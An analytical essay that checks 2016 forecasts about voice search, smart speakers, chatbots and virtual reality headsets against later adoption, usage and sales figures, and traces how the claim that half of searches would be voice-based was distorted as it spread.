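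Western marketers mostly learned of the forecast from Mary Meeker, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, whose annual slides the technology industry read closely. Her *2016 Internet Trends Report* (Meeker, 2016) included a timeline of voice search. According to a summary on the blog Marketerium (2016), the report gave Ng's forecast that half of all searches would use images or speech by 2020. Days later, Search Engine Journal's *Mary Meeker's 2016 Internet Trends Report* (2016), written for marketers, gave the timeframe as "in 5 years", which moved the deadline to 2021.

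A tweet from November 2016, reproduced by the marketing agency Edit, credited comScore, an American audience-measurement firm, with the forecast that half of all searches would be voice searches by 2020. Bizibl's *Just say it* credits the same firm. In *Speaking up*, Stewart wrote of "research from comScore", which made a guess sound like a finding. When Clark asked comScore in January 2020, the firm said that it had never published the forecast, that Ng was the source, and that it explained this whenever anyone asked.

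| Version | What would make up half | Deadline | Condition | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast Company*, September 2014 | Speech or images | September 2019 | If progress continues at its current rate | Ng |
| Meeker, May 2016 | Speech or images | 2020 | None | Ng |
| Search Engine Journal, June 2016 | Speech or images | 2021 | None | Meeker |
| Marketers, from November 2016 | Voice alone | 2020 | None | comScore |

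Almost every omission made the claim bolder. Leaving out images meant that voice alone had to reach the predicted share, and leaving out Baidu extended an argument about people who had never used a keyboard to everyone.

### How many searches people spoke

Nobody has published a good measure of the share of searches made by voice. The usual figure is 20%, from Google in 2016, but sources disagree about which searches it covers. SISTRIX, a company that sells search software, gives it as a share of all American searches, and Adviso as a share of mobile searches. Google itself, in Think with Google (2017), gives it as a share of searches in the Google app on Android phones. SISTRIX adds that Google counts commands such as "set the alarm" as voice queries. Voice therefore probably made up well under 20% of all searches. CNN's *Hey Siri* (2017) nonetheless reported the figure as a sign that voice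 was becoming more popular than typing, although even at 20%, typed searches would be four times as common as spoken ones.

ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* (2019) puts voice at about 13% of searches in 2019 "by some estimations", without naming a source. The agency calculated that reaching 50% would take another 1.3 billion voice queries a day, which implies a total of 3.5 billion searches a day. Google was already handling at least 2 trillion a year, or about 5.5 billion a day, so the agency's total was out of date and the 13% may rest on equally old numbers.

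Surveys are better, but they count people, not searches. If half of all people speak one search in five, voice accounts for about a tenth of searches. SISTRIX asked the same questions of 26,720 people in four countries in December 2017 and of 7,620 in November 2019. It found no significant growth in voice use. Adviso cites a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American mobile users, in which 23% used voice search or voice commands at least once a day and 40% never did.

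Marketers dropped images from the forecast, but image searches are now easier to measure than voice searches. Google said in October 2024 that people made nearly 20 billion visual searches a month with its Lens tool, and in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. That puts images at nearly 5% of searches. Even with a generous 20% for voice, the total is about half of what Ng expected, more than five years after his deadline.

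### Gartner's screenless browsing

In October 2016 the research firm Gartner (2016) forecast that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by 2020. Its analysts reasoned that devices such as Amazon's Echo, a speaker that answers spoken requests, would let people browse while driving, cooking or exercising. Gartner called its own assumptions "provocative". Edit set this figure beside the 50% claim, which made the two look like independent forecasts that agreed. But SISTRIX traced Gartner's forecast to a 2014 Google survey on the habits of people who already used voice search, which did not report what share of people used it.

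Gartner did better than most forecasters in one respect, because it listed signs that readers could use to judge progress. *Surviving Digital Disruption Storm Winds* (ISE Magazine, 2017) reprints them. For example, Gartner predicted that by the end of 2017 screenless speakers would be in more than 10 million homes and more than 5 million iPhone users would be talking to their phones through Apple's AirPods. The speakers easily passed that mark, with about 39 million American adults owning one by then. Anyone checking would have concluded that the forecast was on course.

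The checkpoint measured device ownership, but the forecast was about browsing. In 2020, 27% of American adults owned a smart speaker. If they browsed as much as everyone else and did it all without screens, only about 27% of sessions would have been screenless. Headphone use would have had to account for the rest of the forecast share.

### Smart speakers and the smartphone's curve

Investors and marketers also argued that voice would take over from earlier platforms. CB Insights reports that the investor Jeremy Liew, asked to choose among bots, virtual and augmented reality, and voice, picked voice as the next important platform. He had a good reason, since past platforms grew by finding new customers and voice could reach people who cannot spell or type, including billions in developing countries who were not yet online. However, the product expected to fulfill these hopes was a speaker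 that sold largely to households that already had smartphones.

NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report 2022* (2022) gives the share of American adults who owned one:

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18% | 21% | 27% | 32% | 35% |

*The Rise of Voice* (2018), a presentation by the advertising trade body IAB, says that smart speaker ownership "is growing faster than the iPhone". This compares speakers from several makers with one company's phone. Smart speaker ownership grew more slowly than smartphone ownership as a whole. Four years after the Echo went on sale, 21% of adults owned a smart speaker, while 35% owned a smartphone four years after the iPhone went on sale.

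The number of smart speakers also grew faster than the number of owners. PhoneArena's *While the number of smart speakers in U.S. households rose 78%* reports that speakers in American homes rose from 66.7 million to 118.5 million during 2018. The number of owners grew by only 36%, to 53 million, so much of the growth came from people buying a second or third speaker for another room.

In *Voice Search Will Mature in 2020*, Coates (2020) wrote that voice was where mobile had been ten years earlier. That was about right for ownership, since 27% of adults had a smart speaker in 2020 and 35% had a smartphone in 2011. But smartphone ownership rose to 77% over the next five and a half years, while smart speaker ownership reached 35% in 2022 and was still about a third in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026).

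In the 2022 survey, 62% of people without a smart speaker said they were not at all likely to buy one in the next six months, up from 46% in 2017. The increase hinted at a limit to adoption.

The forecasters look more accurate on household ownership. Adobe's *Rethinking Brand Building In The Era Of Voice* (2018) predicted that 55% of American households would own a smart speaker by 2022. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports that the research firm Parks Associates now finds a smart speaker in half of households with internet access, counting speakers with displays. Counting households, like counting firms, gives a higher share than counting individuals. The forecast was somewhat high and several years early, but it missed by much less than the 50% claim did. Adobe's further prediction, that consumers would stop looking for products themselves and leave the search to their assistants,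 failed.

### Music, weather and Amazon's losses

People used the devices mostly for simple tasks. Morris (2018) describes a 2018 survey in which 70% of respondents played music, 64% asked for the weather and 53% asked random questions. Only 17% ordered food and 16% looked into flights or hotels. In 2022, new buyers gave NPR and Edison the same top three reasons for getting a speaker as buyers had in 2017: listening to music, asking questions without typing, and having a fun new gadget.

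Owners did broaden their use, asking for 12.4 different types of task in a typical week in 2022, up from 7.5 in 2017. The press release from Edison Research (2022) left out "different types" and reported 12.4 tasks a week, which is a different measure and would mean far less use. The survey also found that 44% of owners used their speaker more than in the first month and 21% used it less, so most people had not abandoned the device. But developers could not build much of a business on timers and weather reports.

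Amazon sold its Echo speakers, which run the Alexa assistant, cheaply and expected to earn money when people used them, above all to shop. The Information reported in August 2018 that only about 2% of people with an Alexa device had bought anything by voice that year. According to Business Insider, the division that included Alexa lost more than $3 billion in the first three months of 2022. The Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, put the losses of Amazon's whole devices business at more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. That business also made Kindles and other devices, so Alexa's own loss is not public, and Amazon's managers gave the devices credit for what their owners spent elsewhere on the site. Even so, and although ownership figures did not show it, Alexa had not paid for itself despite being in tens of millions of homes.

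### A bet on voice

Few people who forecast an age of voice staked anything on it, but in 2019 the computer scientists Chris Welty and Lora Aroyo bet on whether voice would become the standard interface to intelligent assistants. Their bet appeared in *The AI Bookie*, a column in *AI Magazine* that publishes bets between researchers under terms meant to make the outcome clear.

*Betting on bets*, by the column's organisers, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, mentioned the bet again in 2021 but gave no result. Their general method for settling bets is to count the share of papers at major AI conferences that support each side. This is a doubtful measure for a question about voice, since researchers can publish many papers about an interface that the public ignores. Judging by what people ordinarily use, voice had not become the standard by 2026, when the most widely used assistant was ChatGPT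 and most people seemed to type to it.

The organisers had published only three full bets in three years, though everyone they asked liked the idea. They suspected that researchers disliked having an even chance of being wrong in public. Marketers who repeated the 50% claim didn't face that risk, because the claim was attributed to comScore.

### Voice in 2026

The case for voice is stronger now than in 2016, when assistants understood little beyond a set of commands. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. It is free for Amazon Prime members and runs on many of the speakers people already own, so many people can try it without paying more, as they could with ChatGPT. But it was never clear that cost was why Alexa's owners used it mainly for music and the weather.

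Alex Smola, a former Amazon scientist who founded the start-up Boson AI, told Fortune (2026) in July that voice models had finally reached the threshold for the next leap in how people use machines. His company was about to release a voice model. Advanced Television cites Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is developing a portable device without a screen. But TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that shipments of smart speakers and displays will fall 6% this year, partly because people can talk to their phones and tablets instead.

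OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users does not separate people who speak from people who type. In spring 2022, NPR and Edison surveyed American adults about their use of voice assistants on all kinds of devices. They found that 62% used one, most often on a phone, and that 57% of those users gave voice commands every day. About 35% of adults were therefore talking to a machine daily half a year before ChatGPT came out, but the survey did not record how many were searching.

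## The chatbot forecasts of 2016

While marketers were repeating the voice forecast in 2016, technology companies were making a similar one about typed conversation. They expected people to shop, book travel and read the news by messaging chatbots, or bots, which are programs that reply in ordinary language. Within two years the forecast seemed to have failed. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, a chatbot that became one of the most widely used products in the world.

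### Conversation as the successor to apps

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said "Bots are the new apps" at the company's developer conference in March 2016, KSDK reported. He described people, digital assistants and bots talking to one another "in the years to come". In one demonstration, Microsoft's assistant Cortana discussed a trip to Ireland and then brought in a Westin Hotels bot, which booked a room. ITPro's *Build 2016* (2016) describes a second scenario, in which Cortana offers a takeaway to someone working late and passes the order to a pizza company's bot.

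Nadella based his case on past platforms. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft talks up 'conversations as a platform' at Build 2016* (2016), he thought conversation could have as profound an effect as the graphical interface, the web and touch had. O'Reilly's *Why 2016 is shaping up to be the Year of the Bot* (2016) gave almost the same list, with mobile in place of touch, and suggested that conversation might come next. It also reported Benedict Evans's hope that chatbots might become the "third runtime", a third environment for running software after the web and installed phone apps.

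Forecasters had reasons besides the list to expect chatbots to succeed. Users don't have to install a bot, and having to install new apps puts many people off them. Messaging also already had a huge audience. Facebook's Messenger and WhatsApp carried 60 billion messages a day, three times as many as all the world's text messages at their peak. But Facebook had its own reason to want the forecast to come true. As Evans pointed out at the time, it had no phone operating system, so it depended on Apple and Google to reach its users.

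Facebook opened Messenger to outside bots in April 2016. It gave developers a "bot engine" made by Wit.ai, a start-up it had bought the year before (*Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage*, Scientific American). David Marcus, who ran Messenger, guaranteed his audience that they would spend far more money on it than they wanted to.

### Tens of thousands of bots

Developers took up the offer quickly. Messenger had more than 30,000 bots by September 2016 and, according to Digiday's *Bots are the new apps, only they suck (for now)*, more than 50,000 a few weeks later. In August, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) reported that over 30,000 developers were building with Microsoft's bot tools.

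Chatbots did not catch on with users. Developers had built more than 20,000 bots on the messaging app Kik in four months, but the venture capitalist Fred Wilson wrote that summer in AVC's *Checking In On Chat Bots* that he would be hard pressed to name a really popular one there or on Messenger, Slack or Telegram. His firm had invested in Kik, so he had an incentive to name one if he could. He still thought bots would find a place, and he had been encouraging founders to consider starting with a bot instead of an app.

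A platform transition was well under way in 2016 if measured by the number of developers, but the tens of thousands of products they had built attracted few users. Anyone who dated the transition by where new effort was going would have been badly wrong.

In February 2017 the technology news site The Information reported that bots on Messenger could handle only about 30% of requests without a person stepping in.

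### Facebook's assistant M

Facebook began testing its own assistant, M, in Messenger in 2015. M could book restaurants and plane tickets, order flowers and deal with customer service departments for users because Facebook's staff did part of the work. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* describes M as a mix of AI and "real humans", open only to a small group of testers.

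Sources differ on the size of the group. ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* gives about 2,000 people in California. Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M, the messenger assistant* cites an unnamed source for "a couple thousand", and SlashGear's *Facebook M shutting down after long-running beta test* reports a few thousand, all in the San Francisco Bay Area. By any of these figures, M reached a tiny fraction of Facebook's 1.37 billion daily users.

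M stayed small because it relied on staff to handle requests. If every daily user had made one request a day, and each request had taken an employee one minute, Facebook would have needed nearly three million people working eight-hour shifts, every day of the year. M could grow only if the software learned to work without them, and after more than two years it had not. Facebook closed the service on 19 January 2018, and Wired responded by declaring that chatbots in general were dead.

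### Why the bots failed

People at the time gave several explanations for why the bots failed. If the language technology was too weak, bots would work once it improved, but if people preferred tapping on menus, better technology would not help.

The evidence for weak language technology is the strongest. Digiday wrote in 2016 that the software needed for casual conversation did not exist yet, whichever messaging app a developer chose. Even a fairly good program could have a failure rate of 70%. If booking a table takes four messages, the bot must understand all four, and its errors are independent, then a bot that understands 74% of messages will complete only 0.74⁴, or 30%, of bookings. To complete 90% of them, it would have to understand more than 97% of messages. Demonstrations misled people because a presenter could choose four messages that worked.

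M was close to an experiment on the question, although Facebook did not design it as one. It used the same messaging app and typed text as other bots, but its staff gave it the understanding that those bots lacked. According to ITPro's report on the closure, its users liked it. In April 2017 Facebook released a version to the general public that only made suggestions during people's chats. It suggested dinner plans to a CNNMoney reporter and a friend who were discussing a novel about corpses drained of blood. The comparison favours the language explanation, but only slightly, because a few thousand Californians with a free personal assistant would probably have liked it in any form.

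Distribution is a weaker explanation. Some people could not find the bots, including a reader who told Wilson that he had searched for how to add one to Messenger and still could not work it out. Promotion did help on Line, a messaging service popular in Japan that made an effort to promote news publishers. *The Wall Street Journal* had 2.7 million subscribers there by the autumn of 2016. But those subscribers had signed up to receive news, which is little evidence of whether they wanted to converse with a newspaper.

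Fox Business' *Facebook's "M" Was Always Doomed* (2018) argued that M failed because it was limited to text and confined to a messaging app. The first explanation was wrong, since ChatGPT was also limited to text when it came out. The second may be right, because ChatGPT had its own website, where it did not compete with messages from friends for attention. Still, Facebook's critics could hardly have predicted that a chatbot would do better without a messaging app's audience of more than a billion people.

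The remaining explanation is that a conversation was worse than a menu. Jeff Veen, a designer at the venture capital firm True Ventures, told Digiday that too many bots were like the automated phone systems everyone hates, and that in nearly all such cases people would be better off with a list of things to tap. Kik's chief executive, Ted Livingston, reached a similar view by looking at WeChat, the Chinese messaging app through which people use many services. Bot enthusiasts often cited it as proof that messaging could replace apps. Livingston observed that WeChat had no major service based on conversation, and that people liked it because they could start using a service instantly, without installing anything.

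The bots that did well in 2016 support Veen and Livingston's view, because they needed almost no understanding of language. DisOrDat, from the news site Mic, asked people to choose between two things, such as a Porsche and a Lamborghini, and passed a million subscribers. A bot from the sports app theScore sent people scores and news about their chosen teams. It sent 2 million updates in one week, after sending 8 million in the previous five months.

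However, one would expect these successes under the language explanation too. If bots cannot understand sentences, the best ones will be those that don't require them. Telling the two explanations apart requires a bot that understands sentences, and none existed until ChatGPT. Its users mostly ask for things that nobody could put on a menu, such as an explanation of a medical letter or a draft of a difficult e-mail. For ordering a pizza, a menu still has the advantage of showing every option and price at a glance.

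I would therefore give the menu explanation a supporting role, is roughly how a sympathetic reader of Livingston might settle it.

Language technology was too weak for bots to handle the open-ended requests that suit conversation, so companies built them for simple tasks, where a menu was already better. For instance, the bots that Microsoft added to Skype in August 2016 searched for flights and concert tickets.

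### ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six years and eight months after Nadella's speech and less than five years after Wired's obituary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). CTV News reports that the number reached 900 million in late February 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives 1.2 billion. Adam Fry, who heads the company's consumer products, repeated that figure on 2 November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

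The number of people is probably somewhat lower than 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities. OpenAI counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie, so it could count someone with two accounts or devices twice. It may have changed the method since. Even if a third of those users were duplicates, 800 million people would be using a chatbot every week.

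OpenAI did not predict the pace exactly either. It had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed that date, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). This miss was small compared with those of 2016, but OpenAI had daily data on its own product and was looking only months ahead.

### What the forecast got right

Microsoft wrote in 2016 that language would become "the new user interface", and for over a billion accounts it now is one. In that sense the forecast was right more than six years early. But Nadella and Facebook imagined thousands of bots inside messaging apps, one for each hotel chain or pizza company, and people instead took up a single general-purpose chatbot with its own website and app. Bots were also supposed to succeed apps, but this chatbot has spread as an app. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest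 app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports a count by the market research firm Sensor Tower that covers the app alone.

Part of the original vision has since come back. Microsoft also expected digital assistants to become "meta apps", through which people would reach everything else. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) let outside developers put their apps inside ChatGPT, and in September 2026 it invited them to launch products there directly. This is close to Cortana calling in the Westin bot. The weekly user count does not measure how many people use other companies' products inside ChatGPT, so it cannot show how far this has succeeded.

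It is also hard to say how wrong Nadella was about the date, because he said only "in the years to come," which easily includes 2022. But the companies and developers who acted on the slogan in 2016 assumed a date, and being six years early was much the same for them as being wrong. A start-up that took Wilson's advice and chose a bot over an app would have needed enough money to last until the technology worked.

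Wired made the opposite mistake in its obituary for chatbots. It was right about M and most Messenger bots, but its conclusion that chatbots were finished depended on language technology staying about as bad as it was. Google researchers had published the transformer seven months earlier, and OpenAI released its first GPT model five months later.

### Why the list could not tell 2016 from 2022

Nadella listed the graphical interface, the web and touch. Nothing had joined the list by 2022, so a forecaster who extrapolated from it would have had the same evidence for conversation in 2016 and 2022. A forecaster who looked for the usual signs of a successor would have wrongly chosen 2016 over 2022. In 2016 the largest technology companies were promoting bots and tens of thousands of developers were building them, but by early 2022 most of that excitement had gone.

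Adding the assumption that a new platform arrives every 10 to 15 years helps very little. Counting from the iPhone's release in 2007, the next platform would arrive between 2017 and 2022. This range excludes 2016 by only a year and supports 2017 as much as 2022.

Computers did get better at handling language between those years, and researchers were measuring the improvement. One test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The program has to identify whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, which is easy for anyone who knows how suitcases work. At a contest in July 2016, the best program got 58% right, compared with 45% for guessing. By 2019 the best programs scored about 90%, close to the human level.

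Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a harder test in 2020, with multiple-choice questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects. Guessing gives a score of 25%. GPT-3 scored 44% that year, and GPT-3.5, the model family on which OpenAI built the first ChatGPT, later scored 70%.

Someone following these scores would have had good reason to say "not yet" in 2016 and "perhaps soon" from about 2019, but would not have predicted the exact year. GPT-3 was available to developers for more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and in that time OpenAI also had to train its models to follow instructions and decide to offer one to the public for free. This account also benefits from some hindsight, because it is easy now to pick the tests that turned out to matter. But Digiday's reporter already knew in 2016 that language was the obstacle, and so did Chris Dixon, who wrote a month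 before Nadella's speech that fully conversational bots were a while off.

One reader who replied to Wilson that summer predicted that somebody would be well on the way to solving natural language by 2025, "if not 2020". One good guess in a long comment thread proves little, and the thread also includes comments mocking the idea of representing words as lists of numbers, which is how the successful models work. But the reader was at least forecasting progress in natural language, on which everything else depended.

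A forecaster in 2016 could have done the same without naming a year, by predicting that people would adopt bots for open-ended requests once bots could complete nine in ten such requests without human help. Anyone could then have tracked the completion rate, which was about three in ten in February 2017.

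## Virtual reality as the platform after the smartphone

Two months before Nadella's speech, the investment bank Goldman Sachs predicted a different successor to the smartphone, virtual and augmented reality. Nadella gave no date for the age of bots, but the bank gave a date, a number of devices and a sum of money. A virtual reality (VR) headset replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene, while augmented reality (AR) adds images to the view of the real world. Goldman Sachs' page promoting the research, *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), opened with the line "The race for the next computing platform may be over."

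Dixon named both technologies among his six candidates that February but gave no sales figures. Goldman's analysts forecast sales for 2025, so readers can now compare their forecast with actual sales.

### Three cases for 2025

Heather Bellini and her colleagues published three scenarios in January 2016:

| Case for 2025 | Hardware | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated uptake | $110 billion | $72 billion | $182 billion |
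| Base case | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Delayed uptake | $15 billion | $8 billion | $23 billion |

In the base case, companies would sell 125 million headsets a year by 2025, at an implied average price of $360. Bellini compared the $80 billion total with the market for desktop PCs. The report's chart put desktop PCs at $62 billion a year for the machines alone, so the comparable figure for headsets is $45 billion.

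Goldman Sachs compared its three forecasts of headset sales, which began in 2015, with sales of smartphones from 2004 and tablets from 2010. The analysts assumed that headsets would catch on far more slowly than either. Manufacturers shipped roughly 700 million smartphones in 2012, the eighth year, while the base case for headsets was less than a fifth of that in the tenth year. The analysts also thought headset prices could fall as smartphone and tablet prices had, by about 5% and 13% a year respectively. They estimated software users and revenue for nine uses, from video games (216 million users and $11.6 billion) to selling houses (300,000 users and $2.6 billion).

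This forecast was cautious by the standards of 2016, but slowing down the smartphone's curve still assumes that the new product will follow the path of a successful one. As their names show, all three cases assume uptake and differ only in its speed.

VR had already failed once. In the early 1990s the British company Virtuality put VR machines in arcades, and in 1995 Nintendo released the Virtual Boy, a viewer on a stand that showed games in red and black. Nintendo dropped it within a year after selling fewer than a million, and Virtuality became insolvent in 1997. Bellini argued that the technology had improved since those attempts. This was a reasonable argument, and a similar one later proved right for chatbots. It can also be tested, because if poor technology had held VR back, sales should have risen as headsets improved.

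### Headset sales since 2016

In 2016 the VR industry shipped 6.3 million devices and took in $1.8 billion, according to the research firm SuperData. Roberts (2017) reported in *VR Sales Numbers Are Wet Blanket on Adoption Hopes* that these figures were below expectations and that most buyers were gamers. Most of the devices were cheap headsets that held a phone, such as Samsung's Gear VR.

Deloitte had published a much plainer forecast for that year, predicting a billion-dollar niche with about 2.5 million headsets sold, mainly to committed video game players. Revenue was higher than forecast, but the description of the customers has remained accurate for ten years. Deloitte was forecasting only one year ahead, which is far easier, and it started from who would buy a headset and what they would use it for.

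Headset sales peaked in 2021, during the pandemic, at 11.2 million by IDC's count, which was 9% of Goldman's base case for 2025. The trend since then depends on which devices are counted. In 2024, for example, VR headset shipments fell 12%, their third annual fall in a row, according to Counterpoint figures reported by MacTech (2025). IDC counted a wider range of devices and found 10% growth.

IDC counts "XR" devices, the trade's term for all the headsets and glasses described here, in two ways. Its headset tracker covers everything with a display in front of the eyes: VR headsets, mixed reality headsets (which use cameras to show the wearer the room as well), AR devices, and "extended reality" glasses, which mostly serve as a large private screen for a phone or games console. Its wider count adds glasses without a display, such as Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a camera, speakers and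 an AI assistant. *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports* (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025) gives the widest figure for 2025, 14.5 million devices.

The same release makes it possible to work out how many of those devices were headsets. The total was 41.6% higher than in 2024, so 2024's total was about 10.2 million. IDC expected VR and mixed reality headsets to fall 42.8% and everything else to grow 211.2%. If x is the number of headsets in 2024, in millions, then

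0.572x + 3.112(10.24 − x) = 14.5

which gives x = 6.8, and about 3.9 million headsets in 2025. A similar calculation from IDC's growth figures for glasses without displays leaves about 5 million devices that have one.

| What the count includes | Devices in 2025 | Share of Goldman's 125 million |
|---|---|---|
| VR and mixed reality headsets | about 3.9 million | 3% |
| The above, plus AR devices and glasses with displays | about 5 million | 4% |
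| The above, plus glasses without displays | 14.5 million | 12% |

Goldman's forecast covered only head-mounted displays, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. The research firm Omdia's figures imply a higher number, about 7 million, but that is still under 6% of the forecast. Positive headlines are based on the last row, which covers the wider category. Ubrani and Llamas (2026), in *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*, reported that category's growth but also a 42.3% fall in shipments of Meta's Quest headsets.

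Headset shipments were still falling in the second quarter of 2026. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* reports 5.1% year-over-year growth across its headset tracker, but only because display glasses grew 79.8%. Mixed reality headsets fell 22.3% and VR headsets 37.6%. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports an 18% fall in VR headsets in the same quarter. Omdia's figures are weaker, with 1.9 million shipments in the first half of 2026, including glasses with displays, according to ICT Business' *XR Headwear Shipments Fell 39 Percent in 1H26*. The three firms disagree about how quickly glasses are growing, but all find that headset shipments are falling.

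Better technology has therefore not brought the climb that Bellini's argument implied. The Oculus Rift cost $599 in 2016 and needed a powerful PC. Meta's Quest 3S launched at $299 in 2024 and needs no computer. George Jijiashvili, an analyst at Omdia, says the Quest 3 and 3S offered better specifications at affordable prices, but few owners upgraded and the audience did not grow much.

### Revenue against the slow case

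The research firms do not seem to publish a revenue total using Goldman's definitions, but their published figures are enough to test the slow case of $23 billion.

IDC's 14.5 million devices would have needed an average price of about $1,030 to reach the slow case's $15 billion of hardware. Meta made 72% of them, and its glasses and headsets started at around $300. At a generous average of $500, the whole category would have brought in $7.3 billion, about half of the slow case. Meta's accounts also suggest that sales fell short of the slow case. Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and glasses, had revenue of $2.21 billion in 2025, according to Auganix's *Reality Labs Burns $19 Billion in 2025*. Customers paid more than that, since shops and Meta's eyewear partner take a share.

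Software spending is harder to estimate. IDC's *From Gaming to Gaining* (2025) forecast nearly $12 billion of spending in 2025 on "apps, services, and related technologies", which could include consultants' fees and perhaps some hardware. ICT Business reports that Omdia counted only $904 million of spending on VR content in 2024. IDC's figure and the wide category of devices give a total of about $19 billion. Omdia's figure and only the 5 million devices that have displays, again at $500 each, give about $3.4 billion. Both totals are below the slow case, so the outcome fell outside the range even though its top was eight times its bottom.

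Goldman's estimate of spending per person was much more accurate than its estimate of the number of users. Its base case for video games works out at $54 per user. Omdia counted 21.9 million VR headsets in active use in 2024, which puts spending on content at about $41 per headset. But Goldman expected 216 million people to play games in VR, about ten times the number of headsets in use for any purpose.

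### The rebound that moved to 2027

Analysts have kept predicting growth. In June 2025, IDC (2025) expected shipments to fall 12% that year because companies had delayed new products, then to grow 87% in 2026 and pass the 2021 peak. After the second quarter of 2026, it expected growth of 9.5% for the year. Both forecasts come from the headset tracker and cover the same four groups of devices, which exclude glasses without displays. IDC's March forecast of 33.5% growth for 2026 covered the wide category, so it is not comparable with these two.

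The miss is larger than the two percentages suggest, because 2025 was also worse than IDC had expected. IDC's figures imply about 7.5 million devices in 2024, so its June 2025 forecast for 2026 works out to more than 12 million. Its current forecast for 2026 is about 5.5 million.

IDC has postponed the rebound it forecast and now expects growth of 78.6% in 2027, when new glasses reach the market. Its longer-term forecast is almost identical apart from the dates. In 2025, IDC expected average growth of 38.6% a year from 2025 to 2029, as TelecomLead's *AR/VR headset market faces 2025 decline before strong rebound in 2026* reported. It now expects 38.4% a year from 2026 to 2030. Even if the 2027 forecast is right, shipments that year would be a little under 10 million, fewer than in 2021.

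The reasons IDC gives for the weak years are real. Companies postponed products and memory chips became more expensive, and Meta raised the prices of the Quest 3 and 3S in April 2026 to cover the cost. But if IDC responds to each missed forecast only by changing the date of the recovery, no result can count against its expectation that one will come. The same was true of Marchetti and Nakicenovic's expectation that fuel shares would return to their lines.

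Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments to fall 12 percent in 2026* reports that Omdia expects shipments of 6.2 million devices in 2026 and 6.5 million in 2027. That is growth of under 5%, while IDC expects nearly 80%. Omdia's 2026 forecast may also be too high. Companies shipped only 1.9 million devices in the first half of the year, so to meet it they would have to ship 4.3 million in the second half, about 9% more than in the second half of 2025.

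### Meta's losses and Apple's headset

Judged by investment, VR looked like a serious candidate for years, mostly because of Meta. Its Reality Labs division lost $17.73 billion in 2024 and $19.19 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss was larger than Goldman's slow-case forecast for worldwide spending on headsets that year. The division also develops AI glasses and AR technology, so not all of the money went to VR.

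Meta is now cutting back on VR. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Reality Labs had revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, 6% less than a year earlier, and lost $4.13 billion. Meta expects the division to lose $18 to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would slow its investment in VR to prioritize "personal superintelligence" and would release new VR devices only when it had major breakthroughs.

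AI has therefore hurt VR by diverting its largest backer's attention and by making its parts more expensive, since IDC attributes the shortage of memory chips to demand from AI. A forecaster who had studied only headsets in 2016 could not have predicted either effect.

Many supporters of VR had been waiting for Apple to enter the market, because it had made the smartphone a mass product. Apple released its headset, the Vision Pro, in February 2024 at $3,499. That July, IDC expected sales of under 500,000 for the year, and MacRumors' *Apple Vision Pro Unlikely to Hit 500,000 Sales This Year, Says IDC* (2024) quotes an IDC analyst as saying that a cheaper model would more than double sales. Apple shipped 390,000 headsets in 2024. It did not release a cheaper model in 2025, but released an upgraded version of the same headset that October.

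Slashdot's *IDC Estimates Apple Shipped Just 45,000 Vision Pros Last Quarter*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says that Apple's manufacturer stopped production at the start of 2025 and that IDC expected only 45,000 shipments in the last quarter of that year. The headline presents this forecast as a result.

The Vision Pro did less badly by revenue. At the list price, 390,000 headsets would bring in nearly $1.4 billion, almost two thirds of Reality Labs' total revenue that year. But a few hundred thousand buyers give developers little reason to make content for the headset, and IDC's Francisco Jeronimo said in 2024 that its success would depend on content regardless of its price.

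### Early, or overtaken by glasses

People who still expect VR to succeed can argue that it is in a long gestation phase, in Dixon's term. The pandemic brought forward purchases, which makes the years since look worse than they were. IDC found that commercial shipments grew 14.9% in 2024, with education up 69.4%, and Counterpoint described demand from companies and governments as resilient in the second quarter of 2026. Some owners also use their headsets often, with VR gamers reporting about 40 sessions a month in 2016.

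The number of headsets in active use fell 8% in 2024, even though Meta had sold more than 20 million of the Quest 2 alone since 2020. This decline is evidence against the view that virtual reality is still in gestation, because a technology at that stage can have few users but should not be losing them. Counting from the arcade machines of the early 1990s, the gestation has also lasted about 35 years, compared with 13 years between the IBM Simon and the iPhone.

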